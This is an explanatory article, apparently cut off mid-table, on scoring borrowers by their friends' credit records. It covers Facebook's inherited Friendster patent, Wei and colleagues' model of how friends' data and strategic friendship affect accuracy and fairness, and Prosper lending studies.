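# Scoring people by their friends and contacts: accuracy, gaming, fairness and law

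## The idea of scoring people by the average of their friends

Lenders normally judge whether someone will repay a loan by how that person handled earlier loans. The FICO score, which most American lenders use, works this way. Since the mid-2000s, some lenders have also looked at the people an applicant knows, including online friends, relatives and contacts stored in a phone. Police in Chicago did something similar with people who had been arrested together. Because people tend to resemble their friends, the friends' records carry some information about the person, which a lender with little else to go on might want.

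A person's *contacts* are the people a score links to that person. An *own-record score* predicts how a person will behave using only their own history, such as past repayment. A *network-based score* makes the same kind of prediction partly or wholly from data about their contacts. The simplest version averages the scores of a few close friends.

### The saying and Cook's objection

Most people meet the averaging idea as self-help. Jim Rohn's official site credits the line "You are the average of the five people you spend the most time with" to Rohn, an American motivational speaker who died in 2009, and presents it as advice (*Jim Rohn Quote about Relationships*). *You Are the Average of the Five People* (2026), an unsigned article based on Rohn's teachings, tells readers to list their five closest companions, ask what those people earn and what habits they have, and add better company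 where needed. It says that anyone who spends time with "five broke people" becomes the sixth. The article also describes a businessman who boasts that he can tell people's futures from their calendars and phone contacts. Unlike the advice, which is about changing yourself, his claim is about predicting what will happen to other people.

In *Personal growth and discrete harmonic functions*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2016) wrote that the saying sounds approximately true but cannot be literally true of everybody. He supposed that everyone's wealth exactly equals the average wealth of their friends. If M is the largest fortune in the group, the friends of the person who has it cannot have more than M, and their average is M, so each of them has exactly M. The same is true of their friends, and so on. If friendships connect the whole group, everyone has M.

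Mathematicians call a function on a network *harmonic* if its value at each point equals the average of the values at the neighbouring points. Cook points out that on a finite connected network, only a constant function is harmonic everywhere. A similar result holds on an infinite grid. Totik (2025), in *The mean value property (corrected version)*, describes a problem in which every square of the grid holds a number between 0 and 1 that equals the average of its four neighbours, and all the numbers must therefore be the same.

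A reader of Cook's post pointed out that companionship need not be mutual, so X could be the average of her five companions while V, one of the five, is the average of a different five. This doesn't make the saying generally true, because the richest person in the network still has five companions and none of them is richer. If companionship isn't mutual, the saying can hold exactly without everyone being equal, but only if the richest people spend all their time with people exactly as rich, and the poorest with people exactly as poor.

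People can more easily be close to the average of their friends than exactly equal to it. For example, if five people in a row are each friends with the people next to them and have savings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars, the middle three have exactly the average of their friends' savings. The two people at the ends have only one friend each, so the average puts the poorest person's savings at 20 thousand dollars instead of 10, and the richest person's at 40 instead of 50. These errors matter little in a saying, but a lender who used the average would be making decisions about the people at the ends as well.

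### The lending rule in Facebook's patent

On 4 August 2015 the US Patent and Trademark Office granted Facebook a patent, *Authorization and authentication based on an individual's social network*, that describes a lending procedure using almost exactly this average. The patent, by the engineer Christopher Lunt, mostly concerns spam and unwanted content, and the lending procedure is its fourth example.

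The lender receives a request with something that identifies the applicant, such as an e-mail address, and asks the social network for a map of the applicant's connections. It also fetches a "black list" of people whom the applicant has flagged, for instance for sending spam. Everyone directly connected to a flagged person goes on a "gray list". The lender's software then searches outwards from the applicant, friend by friend, without passing through anybody on the gray list. The people it reaches go on a "white list", which the lender can restrict to those within a chosen number of steps of the applicant. The lender then averages the credit ratings of the people on the white list. It continues processing the application if the average meets a minimum and otherwise rejects it.

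Who keeps the black list would matter in practice. Lunt explains in a 2016 application with the same title and description that, for loans, the list belongs to the loan applicant, who typically updates it. An applicant who put a friend of a friend with bad debts on the list would therefore remove that person from the average, along with anyone reachable only through that person's friends.

The other is the weighting. Lunt suggests, as an example, a weight of 1/10^N for someone N steps away, so that a friend counts ten times as much as a friend of a friend. But if everybody has 100 friends and no circles overlap, an applicant's 100 friends have a total weight of 10, while the 9,900 friends of friends have a total weight of 99. Without a tight limit on distance, the score would depend mostly on strangers.

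With a limit of one step, the rule is a plain average of the friends' scores. Suppose an applicant has never missed a payment and has a credit score of 760, on a scale from 300 to 850. Her five connected friends score 560, 590, 610, 640 and 700, an average of 620. The lender's minimum is 650, so it turns her down. It does not consider her own score, because it checks an applicant's record only after she passes the test on her friends. A neighbour with a score of 580 and friends who average 720 passes that test and goes on to the next stage.

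If the first applicant disconnects from the friend who scores 560 and connects to someone who scores 720, her average rises to 652 and she passes without changing how she pays her bills. This is *gaming*: changing what a score measures without changing the conduct it is meant to predict. It also harms the person she drops. *Don't Let Facebook Likes Sway Credit Decisions* (NextBillion, 2016) asked what would happen if people had to cut certain relatives out of their digital lives before they could refinance a student loan.

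The digital-rights network EDRi, in *Facebook patent* (2015), questioned whether having friends with bad scores is a valid reason to consider someone a bad risk. It expected the rule to do the most harm to people with little access to banks or with past credit problems, who might turn to more expensive lenders.

### Where the rule came from, and whether anyone used it

The idea came to Facebook from Friendster, an earlier social network where Lunt was head of engineering. Friendster filed the original application on 22 July 2004, when Facebook was less than six months old. According to the ownership record of the original patent, Lunt assigned his rights to Friendster that same day, and Friendster assigned them to Facebook on 13 May 2010. Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Your Facebook friends could be the ticket to your next loan* that Facebook had bought Friendster's whole patent portfolio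 for $40 million.

The 2015 grant was one of several patents that Facebook drew from the 2004 text. American law lets an applicant file a "continuation", which reuses an old description and its early filing date but makes new claims. A patent's owner can stop others from doing only what the claims cover, so a procedure that appears only in the description is not protected. Friendster's 2004 application, published under the same title, claimed a method of authenticating a person by the "authentication ratings" of connected people, which is general enough to include the loan rule. The later patents have different claims. All 20 claims in a sister patent with the same title, Lunt (2012), concern whether to transmit one user's content to another. The two independent claims in the 2012 application behind the August 2015 patent also concern blocking content. The August 2015 headlines about lenders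 judging people by their Facebook friends were therefore based on an eleven-year-old passage in the description, which Facebook had inherited.

The patent is therefore weak evidence that Facebook meant to enter the lending business. Quartz reported in *Facebook's new patent lets lenders reject a loan* that Facebook declined to comment, and guessed that the loan passage might be a superfluous part of the Friendster bundle. Facebook also let the original patent lapse in October 2016 by not paying the maintenance fee, and didn't have it reinstated until December 2020.

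No lender appears to have run the averaging rule as Lunt wrote it. Some did plan to use Facebook profiles more broadly, but *Lenders Are Dropping Plans to Judge You by Your Facebook Friends* (Lorenzetti, 2016) reported that by February 2016 they were giving up, partly because Facebook had restricted outside companies' access to its members' data in May 2015. The data the rule needed had therefore become hard to get three months before the patent was granted, and before most people had heard of the rule. Lorenzetti also mentions hints from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that it might regulate a platform as a consumer-reporting agency if the platform's data fed loan decisions. The credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion told the Boston broadcaster WGBH, in *Could Your Social Media Footprint Step on Your Credit History* (2015), that they did not use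 social media in consumer credit scores.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, currently prohibits anyone who builds on its data from using it for "eligibility determinations about people", including decisions about credit. This wording comes from the copy of Meta's terms on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

Lenddo, a start-up that lent in developing countries, came closest to using the rule in practice. Citing CNN, Mother Jones reported in *Your Facebook Friends Could Soon Prevent You From Getting a Loan* (2013) that Lenddo could turn down an applicant for being Facebook friends with someone who had repaid a loan late, and that frequent contact with that friend hurt the applicant's chances further. One such friend could therefore count against an applicant whatever the average of the others.

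### When friends' records could help

The commercial case for scoring people by their friends is that it could help lenders assess people with a *thin file*, a credit record too short or sparse to score reliably on its own. They may be young, recent immigrants, or people who have never borrowed. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, described lenders such as Lenddo, Neo Finance and Affirm as turning to social data especially for applicants with a "scant or spotty" history. There are other ways to score these people. FICO built a separate score, FICO Score XD, for people it cannot score on ordinary credit data, and its software first checks whether the ordinary score is available.

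The weight a lender gives to friends' records should depend on how much it already knows about the applicant, because they add little to twenty years of the applicant's own repayments. A network-based score could be useful for people with little credit history and nearly worthless for everyone else. A single accuracy figure for all applicants can hide this difference.

The usual accuracy measure is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose a model gives two defaulters risk scores of 30 and 12, and three repayers 20, 8 and 5. Of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the model orders five correctly and one wrongly (12 against 20), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model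 can have a high AUC while overstating everybody's risk. It also doesn't show why the ranking works.

### Homophily and influence

Friends resemble each other for at least two reasons. *Homophily* is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, in race and class as well as habits. *Influence* is the effect of contacts on a person's conduct. Cook thinks cause and effect "go both ways", but he cites no study of how much homophily and influence each contribute. Rohn's saying, as his site explains it, is only about influence.

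Choosing friends like oneself and becoming like one's friends can produce the same correlation. Suppose two towns each have 200 people, everyone has one close friend, and half the people pay their bills on time while the other half pay late. In the first town, people choose friends like themselves and nobody's habits ever change, and 80 of the 100 pairs match. In the second town, a school seated children at random and each child befriended whoever sat alongside, so only 50 pairs matched at first. Then one friend took up the other's habits in 30 of the 50 mismatched pairs, so 80 pairs now match there too. Late payers became punctual as often as the reverse, so half the town still pays on time.

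A lender with data from a single point in time sees that, in both towns, 80 per cent of late payers and 20 per cent of punctual payers have a late-paying friend. A score that rates people as risky when their friend pays late has an AUC of 0.80 in both. As long as nobody reacts to the score, the lender has no commercial reason to care which town it is in.

But people react to being scored. Suppose a late payer in each town swaps her late-paying friend for a punctual one. In the first town, she is certain to go on paying late. In the second, judging by what happened to the mismatched pairs, she has a 70 per cent chance of still paying late. In the snapshot, someone with a punctual friend has only a 20 per cent chance of being a late payer, so the score badly underestimates her risk in both towns. In the second town, influence makes part of her improvement real, but on these numbers her score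 improves far more than her conduct does. Her new friend there also has a 30 per cent chance of picking up her habits.

Such swaps also do more social harm when friends influence each other. If a punctual person drops a struggling friend to protect her own score, the friend loses her company in both towns, but in the second town the friend also loses a fair chance of becoming punctual.

Blame also differs between homophily and influence. Under homophily, the friend is only a clue about the applicant. Either she already pays late, which is her own fault, or she is one of the 20 per cent for whom the clue is wrong, and the lender penalises her for a trait she lacks. Under influence, the friend is partly a cause of her late payment, so it is harder to say how far she is responsible for it, particularly when the contact is a brother or neighbour she did not choose.

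Friends may also have similar outcomes because they share circumstances. Two friends who work at the same factory may both miss payments when it closes, even if neither copied the other and they didn't become friends because of similar habits. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs records from before and after the friendship began, or a setting in which people met almost by chance. Lenders who want only a prediction seldom have a reason to collect such data.

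### Two meanings of "individual judgement"

People who compare network-based scores with "individual judgement" may use the term to mean either judging a person on their own record or a human assessor's opinion of the person, such as a loan officer's view after an interview.

To compare friends' data with a person's own record, a researcher takes borrowers whose outcomes are known, computes both kinds of score and compares the AUCs, or adds the friends' data to the own-record score and checks whether the AUC rises. Comparing a score with a human assessor also requires a record of what the assessor thought of the same applicants before the outcome. Applicants the assessor turned down never got a loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid it. Suppose a loan officer's rankings had an AUC of 0.58, a network-based score 0.65 and an own-record score 0.72. "The network beats individual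 judgement" would then be true if it meant the loan officer's judgement, but false if it meant judging people by their own records.

People who say fairness requires a lender to treat them as individuals usually want it to look at their own record. A human assessor may not do that. For example, a bank manager who refuses a man a loan because of his family's reputation is using human judgement but still judging him by his contacts.

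Lenddo's chief executive, Jeff Stewart, told CNN, in remarks quoted by Mother Jones, that people are "really good at knowing who is trustworthy" in their community. On this view, a friend who has known the applicant for years and stayed has in effect judged them trustworthy. That is a reason, besides homophily and influence, to expect friends' records to be informative about the applicant. But it holds only if people choose their friends for ordinary reasons, and not if they accept a connection to help someone get a loan.

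## A mathematical model of what friends' records add

In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) modeled what friends' records add to a credit score when people choose friends for ordinary reasons, and what changes when they choose friends with the score in mind. They proved their results from assumptions about how people make friends and what a lender can see, without using data on borrowers.

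Wei and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions hold, friends' records make a lender's estimate more accurate. A more accurate estimate helps some applicants and hurts others. The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *No credit history?* (2016), presented the paper as a broader finding that financially responsible friends help people get loans, and that network data makes more credit available to society as a whole.

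### Friends' records as extra measurements

In the model, each person has a level of creditworthiness, x. People learn each other's x when they meet, but the lender never sees it. Creditworthiness varies so widely across the population that the lender starts with almost no idea of an applicant's x.

People meet rarely and by chance. Each pair has a random "match value" that represents how well they get on for reasons other than money. Each person's pleasure from the friendship is the match value minus the gap between their levels of creditworthiness, and they become friends if the result is above zero. The model therefore assumes homophily. With the paper's distribution of match values, two people who meet become friends with probability e^(−d²/2), where d is the gap between them. This probability is 88 per cent for a gap of 0.5, 61 per cent for a gap of 1 and 14 per cent for a gap of 2.

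The lender has a record for each person, which equals x plus a random error. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by the variance (the average squared size) of its error, so more accurate estimates have higher precision. The precision of a record, c, is 1 if records are typically wrong by 1 unit and 4 if they are typically wrong by half a unit.

A friend's record also measures the applicant, but less precisely, because the friend is a different person. Under the friendship rule, the gap between an applicant and a friend has a variance of 1. The friend's record adds its own error, with a variance of 1/c. As a measurement of the applicant, the friend's record therefore has a total error variance of 1 + 1/c and a precision of 1/(1 + 1/c), or c/(c+1).

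When measurements err independently, their precisions add up. The applicant's own record contributes c and each of n friends contributes c/(c+1), so the precision of the combined estimate is

c + n·c/(c+1).

The best estimate is a weighted average in which each record's weight is its precision divided by the total precision. The applicant's record always gets c + 1 times the weight of any one friend's. A friend's record can never add more than 1 to the precision, because even perfect knowledge of the friend would not show how the applicant differs from the friend.

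Wei told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that a person's credit score is one signal, a friend's score is another, and many signals together can be much more precise. In the formula, the gain in precision depends heavily on c.

### How much weight five friends deserve

The units of the model are fixed so that friends typically differ by about 1. The number c therefore compares two things: how much friends differ from each other, and how much records err. It is low when records are poor or when friends are very alike. For an applicant with five friends, the formula gives these results:

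| Precision of each record (c) | Own record alone | Five friends' average alone | Both together | Friends' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 31% |

The average of five friends' records is more informative than the applicant's own record only when c is below 4. Wei and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their formula, in which five friends together contribute 5c/(c+1). That is more than c only if c + 1 is less than 5. With n friends the threshold is n − 1. In terms of errors, five friends' records are more informative only if the applicant's own record is typically wrong by more than half the usual gap between two friends.

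The rule in Facebook's patent, which averages the friends' scores and ignores the applicant's, is not the best choice at any value of c, because the friends' share only approaches five-sixths even when records are nearly worthless. Suppose that friends' true scores typically differ by 100 points. At c = 1, when records are also typically wrong by 100 points, the model's estimate for the earlier applicant, who scores 760 and whose friends average 620, is 660. At c = 10 it is 716. Her neighbour, who scores 580 and whose friends average 720, gets 680 at c = 1 and 624 at c = 10. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how good the records are, so a lender that does not know c cannot tell which is the better risk.

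Friends' records also affect the interest rate on a loan. Wei and colleagues convert the estimate into a probability of repayment and assume the lender charges the rate at which it breaks even. If two people both have a record of 2.5 on the model's scale, but one has friends averaging 3 and the other has friends averaging 2, the first would pay 5.7 per cent and the second 11.7 per cent at c = 1. At c = 10, they would pay 7.0 and 9.6 per cent.

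The paper gives everybody the same c, so it leaves out the case that interests lenders most, in which someone with little credit history has friends with a lot. The same reasoning still applies. Someone with no record but five friends whose records have c = 10 gets an estimate with a precision of 4.5, better than a fairly good record of her own would give. If her friends' records have c = 0.1, the precision is 0.45. Friends' records could therefore greatly improve the estimate for a recent immigrant whose relatives have borrowed for decades, but they would help much less where hardly anybody has a record. Wei told Omnia that the method could supply necessary data in countries such as India and Mexico, where many people borrow for the first time. That would work only if the lender has some other good information about the friends.

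### Friends of friends

A lender could also use the records of friends' friends. Wei and colleagues solve the model for any network and prove that the largest possible weight on a person's record shrinks with each step away from the applicant. In one of their examples, four people form a chain, each friends with the next, and c is 1. The best estimate for the person at one end gives her own record a weight of 0.62, her friend's 0.24, the friend's friend's 0.10 and the last person's 0.05.

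Most of the gain therefore comes from direct friends, and a lender doesn't need a map of the whole network. In this example a friend's friend counts about two-fifths as much as a friend, so the weights fall more slowly than under the patent, where they fall tenfold at each step.

### When people choose friends to raise their scores

These results hold if people make friends as they did before anyone scored them. Wei and colleagues next model people who value both the pleasure of friendship and a high score, with α as the importance of the score relative to friendship.

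A friend with lower creditworthiness now lowers a person's score, so people accept such friends only when they get on especially well. Let s measure this selectivity, with s = 1 meaning that people ignore the score. Two people who meet now become friends with probability e^(−s·d²/2). People are at least as willing as before to befriend those with higher creditworthiness, but this doesn't change the probability, because both people must consent and the one with higher creditworthiness is more selective.

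When people are more selective, their average number of friends falls from N to N/√s. The friends they keep are more like them, so each friend's record is more informative to the lender, and its contribution rises from c/(c+1) to cs/(c+s). The lender's estimate can therefore become more or less accurate. If N = 5 and s rises from 1 to 1.5, the average number of friends falls from 5 to 4.1. Precision then falls from 3.50 to 3.45 at c = 1 but rises from 8.0 to 8.5 at c = 4.

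In this formula, precision is highest when s equals c, and it stays above its starting level as long as s is below c². If c is 1 or less, any selectivity makes the scores less accurate. If c is 4, people would have to become sixteen times as selective before the lender lost accuracy. Wei and colleagues prove that selectivity settles somewhere between 1 and (1 − α/N)^(−2). With five friends on average and α = 1, the upper limit is about 1.56, so the lender is sure to gain if c is at least 1.25. Both numbers rise as people care more about their scores.

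This is a problem for the commercial case, because friends' records add the most, relative to an applicant's own, where records are poor, and that is also where selectivity lowers accuracy. But the loss is modest. At c = 1, if people became four times as selective and halved their circles, precision would fall only from 3.5 to 3.0, which is still three times what an applicant's own record provides.

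Borrowers gain little by being more selective about their friends. If one person alone raises her selectivity from 1 to 1.5, her expected score rises by about 10 points, according to the paper's equations with c = 1 and a scale on which friends typically differ by 100 points. If everybody does the same, the gain disappears, because people above her now turn her down as often as she turns down people below her. Each person's score is then, on average, back at their true level, but they have lost 18 per cent of their friends and 3 per cent of the pleasure they got from friendship. The loss of pleasure is small because most of the friendships they give up were barely worth having.

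The friendships that disappear are also mostly those between unequal people. When s rises from 1 to 1.5, the chance that two people become friends after meeting falls from 88 to 83 per cent if the gap between them is 0.5, and from 14 to 5 per cent if the gap is 2. People sort themselves into smaller groups of financial equals, which Wei and colleagues call fragmentation. A person in financial difficulty then knows fewer people who are better off, and may lose their help and advice along with any benefit to her score. The model does not count that loss, because the only benefit of friendship in the model is the pleasure of it.

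### Why people with poor records avoid one another

To see who avoids whom, Wei and colleagues simplify the model. Half the people are good payers and half are poor payers. The lender's record labels each person good or poor, sometimes wrongly. Two people of the same kind always become friends if they meet, and two of different kinds do so with some lower probability.

The paper's charts use a label that is wrong 40 per cent of the time and a 60 per cent chance that a mixed pair becomes friends. With these values, a good label multiplies a person's odds of being a good payer by 1.5, and a bad one divides them by 1.5. Each friend with a good label multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and each friend with a bad label divides them by the same amount. A person with a bad label therefore needs about four more friends with good labels than with bad ones to cancel its effect.

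Once people care about their scores, good payers become choosier about befriending poor payers. More surprisingly, poor payers start to turn each other down, even though they would enjoy each other's company, because each such friend is further evidence against them. This is discrimination by a group against its own members, whereas economists usually study discrimination by one group against another.

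Good payers avoid poor payers more than poor payers avoid one another. Good payers always accept each other, so they end up with more friends, and the number of friends a person has helps predict whether she is a good payer. A poor payer who refuses nearly everyone like herself has few friends left, which makes her look like a poor payer. Her expected score is therefore highest at a moderate level of avoidance, beyond which having fewer friends lowers it more than having better ones raises it. A lender would have a reason to look at how many friends an applicant has, even if friendliness has nothing to do with repaying loans. The number would be informative only because people had reacted to the scores.

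If good payers don't need credit, they choose friends as they always did, but poor payers still avoid one another because they need loans. Wei and colleagues therefore expect the people who most need credit to become isolated even from others in the same position. They also note that moderate avoidance makes poor payers harder for the lender to spot, which raises their scores, so as a group they may prefer some avoidance to none.

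The economist Tirole reaches a related result in *Digital Dystopia*, which models a government that publishes a score for each citizen and lowers it for anyone who associates with dissenters. He too assumes that a relationship needs the consent of both sides. Among people with weak ties, such as strangers in a large city, citizens with good scores refuse to deal with dissenters. Some people then stop dissenting to avoid being shunned, but they treat others no better than before.

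Tirole finds that the policy fails in a society of strong ties, such as families and villages. People there judge each other by what they see for themselves, so the score has no effect and all relationships survive. Borrowers cannot rely on this protection, because the lender who reads a credit score does not know the applicant. A close family's good opinion of a cousin does not change how the cousin's debts affect the applicant's score.

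### When the pressure makes people improve

The model so far treats creditworthiness as fixed. Wei and colleagues extend it by letting poor payers make an effort to improve, and an effort of 0.2 gives them a 20 per cent chance of becoming good payers. They assume that effort is easier or more rewarding when a person's friends are good payers or are trying to become so. In the main version of this extension, everyone, including poor payers, dislikes having poor payers as friends.

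Their example has four poor payers. Friendship is worth 0.5 to each person, minus the chance that the friend remains a poor payer. If none of the four are friends, each makes an effort of 1/5 and ends up with a benefit of 0.1. If all four are friends, each makes an effort of 1/2 and ends up with 0.625.

Both situations can last. If two of the isolated people became friends, each would raise their effort only to 1/4. Each would then have a friend with a 75 per cent chance of remaining a poor payer, and the harm from that would outweigh the benefits of the friendship and the extra effort. If anyone in the group of four dropped a friend, effort would become harder for both of them, and everyone in the group would make less effort.

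Pressure to improve therefore acts on people who have kept their friends. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which the same scores give people with poor records a reason to drop one another. The result also depends on what people want from friends. If they simply prefer friends like themselves, a person whose friends are mostly poor payers making little effort has a reason to do the same, because improving would set her apart from them. Friends who are good payers raise a person's effort under either assumption.

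Some people may instead put their effort into meeting the right friends. When everyone needs credit equally, good payers network more than poor payers because the people they meet are more likely to accept them. Poor payers network harder than good payers only when they need credit much more, and they may then bring the two groups closer together.

Liang and Madsen (2024), in *Data and incentives*, give a reason to expect people to make less effort when they are judged partly on new data. In their model, a firm sees a result, such as a worker's output, that is the sum of effort, lasting quality and passing luck. The firm uses the result to guess the person's quality, and the person works hard to raise the guess. If the firm gets new data about quality, the person's effort changes the guess less, and average effort falls. New data about luck has the opposite effect, because it makes the result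 a clearer guide to quality.

The model of Wei and colleagues treats friends' records as data about lasting quality, and its weights show how much those records might weaken the reward for paying on time. With no friends in the score, a person who improves her record by one unit raises her score by one unit. With five friends, the same improvement raises it by 0.29 at c = 1 and by 0.69 at c = 10, so at c = 1 she has lost most of the reward. The help she gets from good company has the opposite effect, and neither paper measures which is stronger. This matters to lenders as much as accuracy does, since a lender using a slightly more accurate score may still lose money if the score makes people less careful to repay.

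### Where the assumptions could fail

The most important assumption in Wei and colleagues' model is that differences in creditworthiness across the population grow without limit, while the gap between friends stays at about 1. In that limit, the correlation between two friends' creditworthiness approaches 1, so friends are nearly identical compared with strangers.

Friends' records add much less when the resemblance between friends is weaker. Suppose the correlation between friends' creditworthiness is 0.3, and that creditworthiness and the noise in records each have a variance of 1. An applicant's own record then adds 1 to the precision of the lender's estimate. A friend's record adds 0.3²/(1 − 0.3² + 1), or 0.047, so five friends' records add less than a quarter of what her own does. Even perfect knowledge of all five friends' creditworthiness would add only about half as much as her own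 noisy record. These figures are not in the paper, but they use its rule for combining measurements. The value of friends' records therefore depends on how closely friends resemble each other in repaying loans, which has to be measured from data.

The formula also requires the errors in different people's records to be independent. A shared misfortune, such as the closure of a factory where the friends all work, makes their records wrong in the same direction. Suppose c is 1, the applicant has five friends, and half of the variance in each record's error comes from a shock that affects all six people. A lender using the model's weights would calculate a precision of 3.5, but the actual precision would be about 1.4, hardly better than the 1 it gets from the applicant's record alone. Adding more friends from the factory would not help much, because the shared error does not average out.

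Shared events can even reverse the meaning of a friend's bad record. In *Data and Incentives*, an earlier version of their paper, Liang and Madsen (2020) distinguish people who are alike in lasting quality from people who have merely gone through the same events, such as drivers who commute on the same road. In the second case, other drivers' bad results are evidence that the road was bad, which gives an insurer a reason to think better of each driver. By the same logic, a friend's missed payment in the month the factory closed should count in the applicant's favour, but a score that always treats friends' missed payments as bad news would count it against them.

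Liang and Madsen also show that links through quality reduce effort, as above, while links through circumstances increase it. Once the insurer has allowed for the bad road, each driver's own record is better evidence about the driver, which gives drivers more reason to make an effort. They conclude that a regulation treating all such data alike would be too crude. A lender that sees only that two people know each other cannot tell which kind of link they have.

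The model also applies only to ties that both people have agreed to. Wei and colleagues note that if people could connect to others without their agreement, everyone could link to someone with a high score, and a lender would learn nothing from the link. A Facebook friendship requires both people to agree, but following someone on Twitter or saving a number in a phone usually does not. A lender that pooled all of these would be mixing ties the model covers with ties it doesn't.

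Consent also does not guarantee that two people know much about each other. In the main model, people learn each other's creditworthiness as soon as they meet. Wei and colleagues also consider strong ties, in which people learn this, and weak ties, in which they do not. They find that only strong ties help the lender, because people cannot sort themselves by creditworthiness they cannot see. Someone with 200 online friends may have only five strong ties. In practice, people may still sort themselves by things related to repayment, such as job or neighbourhood, without knowing about each other's debts.

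Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information*, removed another restriction by letting creditworthiness and friendships change from one period to the next. People in their model choose new contacts by looking at others' latest published scores. Using the contacts still raises precision in every period. Each contact adds 1 to precision, instead of c/(c+1), because people now match on a published number that the lender knows exactly. But Li and colleagues assumed the theory's main premise, that people prefer contacts with similar credit, rather than checking it, and they tested their method on simulated clients.

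Wei and colleagues leave bought friendships out of their model. They reason that such a trade could exist only if lenders could not tell a bought friend from a real one, sellers earned more than they lost through their own lower scores, and the trade was rare enough that lenders still found friends' data worth using. They expect that buying friends would make the scores less accurate. Americans have paid to be added to strangers' credit-card accounts, so a trade in friendships is plausible. In the model, someone with five friends who swaps one of them for a bought friend scoring 200 points higher gains 29 points at c = 1 and 12.5 points at c = 10. People with the thinnest files would gain the most from buying friends, and lenders most need the friends to be real when scoring these people.

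## Prosper: loans to borrowers with online friends

Wei and colleagues' model includes no real borrowers, but several research teams have studied them on Prosper, an American website that opened to the public in February 2006 and let strangers lend money to one another. Borrowers there could display online friends, join groups and collect endorsements, and lenders saw all of this before deciding whether to lend. Prosper also published its records, including failed loan requests and the monthly repayments on funded loans. Researchers could therefore check how lenders judged borrowers by their friends, and whether those judgments were right.

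Lenders on Prosper saw whether a borrower had friends on the site, what roles those friends had there, and whether they had put money into the loan, but nobody averaged the friends' credit scores.

### How the auctions worked

A borrower posted a "listing" with the amount she wanted, up to $25,000, and the highest interest rate she would pay. She could add a photo and explain why she needed the money. All loans ran for three years without collateral. Prosper got her credit report from the credit bureau Experian but showed lenders only a letter grade for a band of scores, such as A for 720 to 759, and facts such as overdue debts.

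Each lender bid $50 or more and named the lowest rate they would accept. The loan went ahead if the bids covered the whole amount. If bids exceeded that amount, the lenders asking for the lowest rates won, so competition could push the rate down. Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, studied 293,808 listings posted between June 2006 and July 2008, of which 25,008 (8.5 per cent) became loans. The average loan was about $6,300 at 17.9 per cent interest.

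Two members could become friends on the site if both agreed. From February 2007 a friend could endorse a listing with a message to other lenders and could also bid on it, and Prosper highlighted friends' bids. Members could also form groups, each with a leader who decided whom to admit and was supposed to coach borrowers and monitor their repayments. But neither friends nor leaders had to pay if the borrower defaulted, and lenders could not check whether online friends knew each other offline. Friends, group members and group leaders supplied only 1 to 5 per cent of the money lent to borrowers who had them.

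### Friends who lend

*Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, 2013) concluded that friendships on Prosper were associated with more funding, lower interest rates and fewer defaults, and that the size of these effects depended on who the friends were. The figures here come from a 2009 version of the study, *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms*, which used 205,132 listings from January 2007 to May 2008. Lenders fully funded 16,500 of them. The success rate was 10.8 per cent for borrowers with friends and about 7 per cent for those without.

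Lin and colleagues sorted borrowers' friends into increasingly narrow types. Some friends had only registered with an e-mail address, while others had passed Prosper's identity checks as borrowers or lenders. Some of the lenders had already made loans on the site, some had bid on the borrower's listing, and some of those bids had won.

The researchers then estimated how each type of friend affected the *hazard* of default, the chance that a borrower who has kept up so far defaults in the next short period. They counted a loan as in default once a payment was two months late, and held the borrower's credit grade, debts and other visible facts constant. Each additional friend changed the hazard as follows.

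| Type of friend | Change in hazard of default per friend |
|---|---|
| Any friend | No clear effect |
| Registered with an e-mail address only | +5% (could be chance) |
| Verified as a lender | −9% |
| Had already lent on Prosper | −12% |
| Bid on this borrower's loan | −14% |
| Bid on this borrower's loan and won | −21% |

The number of friends a borrower had did not by itself predict default. Endorsements did not predict it either, which Lin and colleagues expected, since a friend gives up nothing by endorsing a borrower.

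Strangers favored borrowers with the same types of friends, and they also reacted when friends didn't bid. If a borrower's friends had registered as lenders but had never lent and did not bid on her listing, she was less likely to get her loan, and her interest rate was about 0.2 percentage points higher. Treating a friend's failure to bid as a bad sign may be sensible when the friend has money to lend, but strangers couldn't tell from the page whether a friend could spare $50.

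Borrowers whose friends had more defaults were riskier, a result that comes closer to the averaging idea. Lin and colleagues mention this only among their robustness tests and do not try to separate homophily from influence or shared misfortune. They also counted friends' defaults instead of averaging friends' records, so a borrower with many friends was more likely to have a defaulter among them.

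### Most ties went with worse repayment

Freedman and Jin studied the same market and reached much more sceptical conclusions. They found that lenders favoured borrowers with social ties, but that most borrowers with ties were more likely to pay late or default.

They followed every loan for its full three years and compared loans that looked alike on the facts a lender could see. They also calculated the lender's *internal rate of return*, the yearly yield after accounting for interest, missed payments and early repayment. Comparing returns is a useful test of whether lenders understood the ties. Lenders who did would have charged risky borrowers more and safe ones less until all loans earned about the same. If loans with a certain kind of tie had low returns, lenders had therefore overrated that tie.

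The table gives the differences in percentage points between loans with each kind of tie and similar loans without it.

| Tie | Share of all loans | Chance of funding | Interest rate | Late or in default in a given month | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a group | 42% | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Group leader endorsed, no bid | 3% | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 (could be chance) | +1.9 |
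| Group leader endorsed and bid | 12% | +6.2 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Friend endorsed, no bid | 15% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Friend endorsed and bid | 4% | +3.4 | −0.6 | −4.1 | +6.0 |

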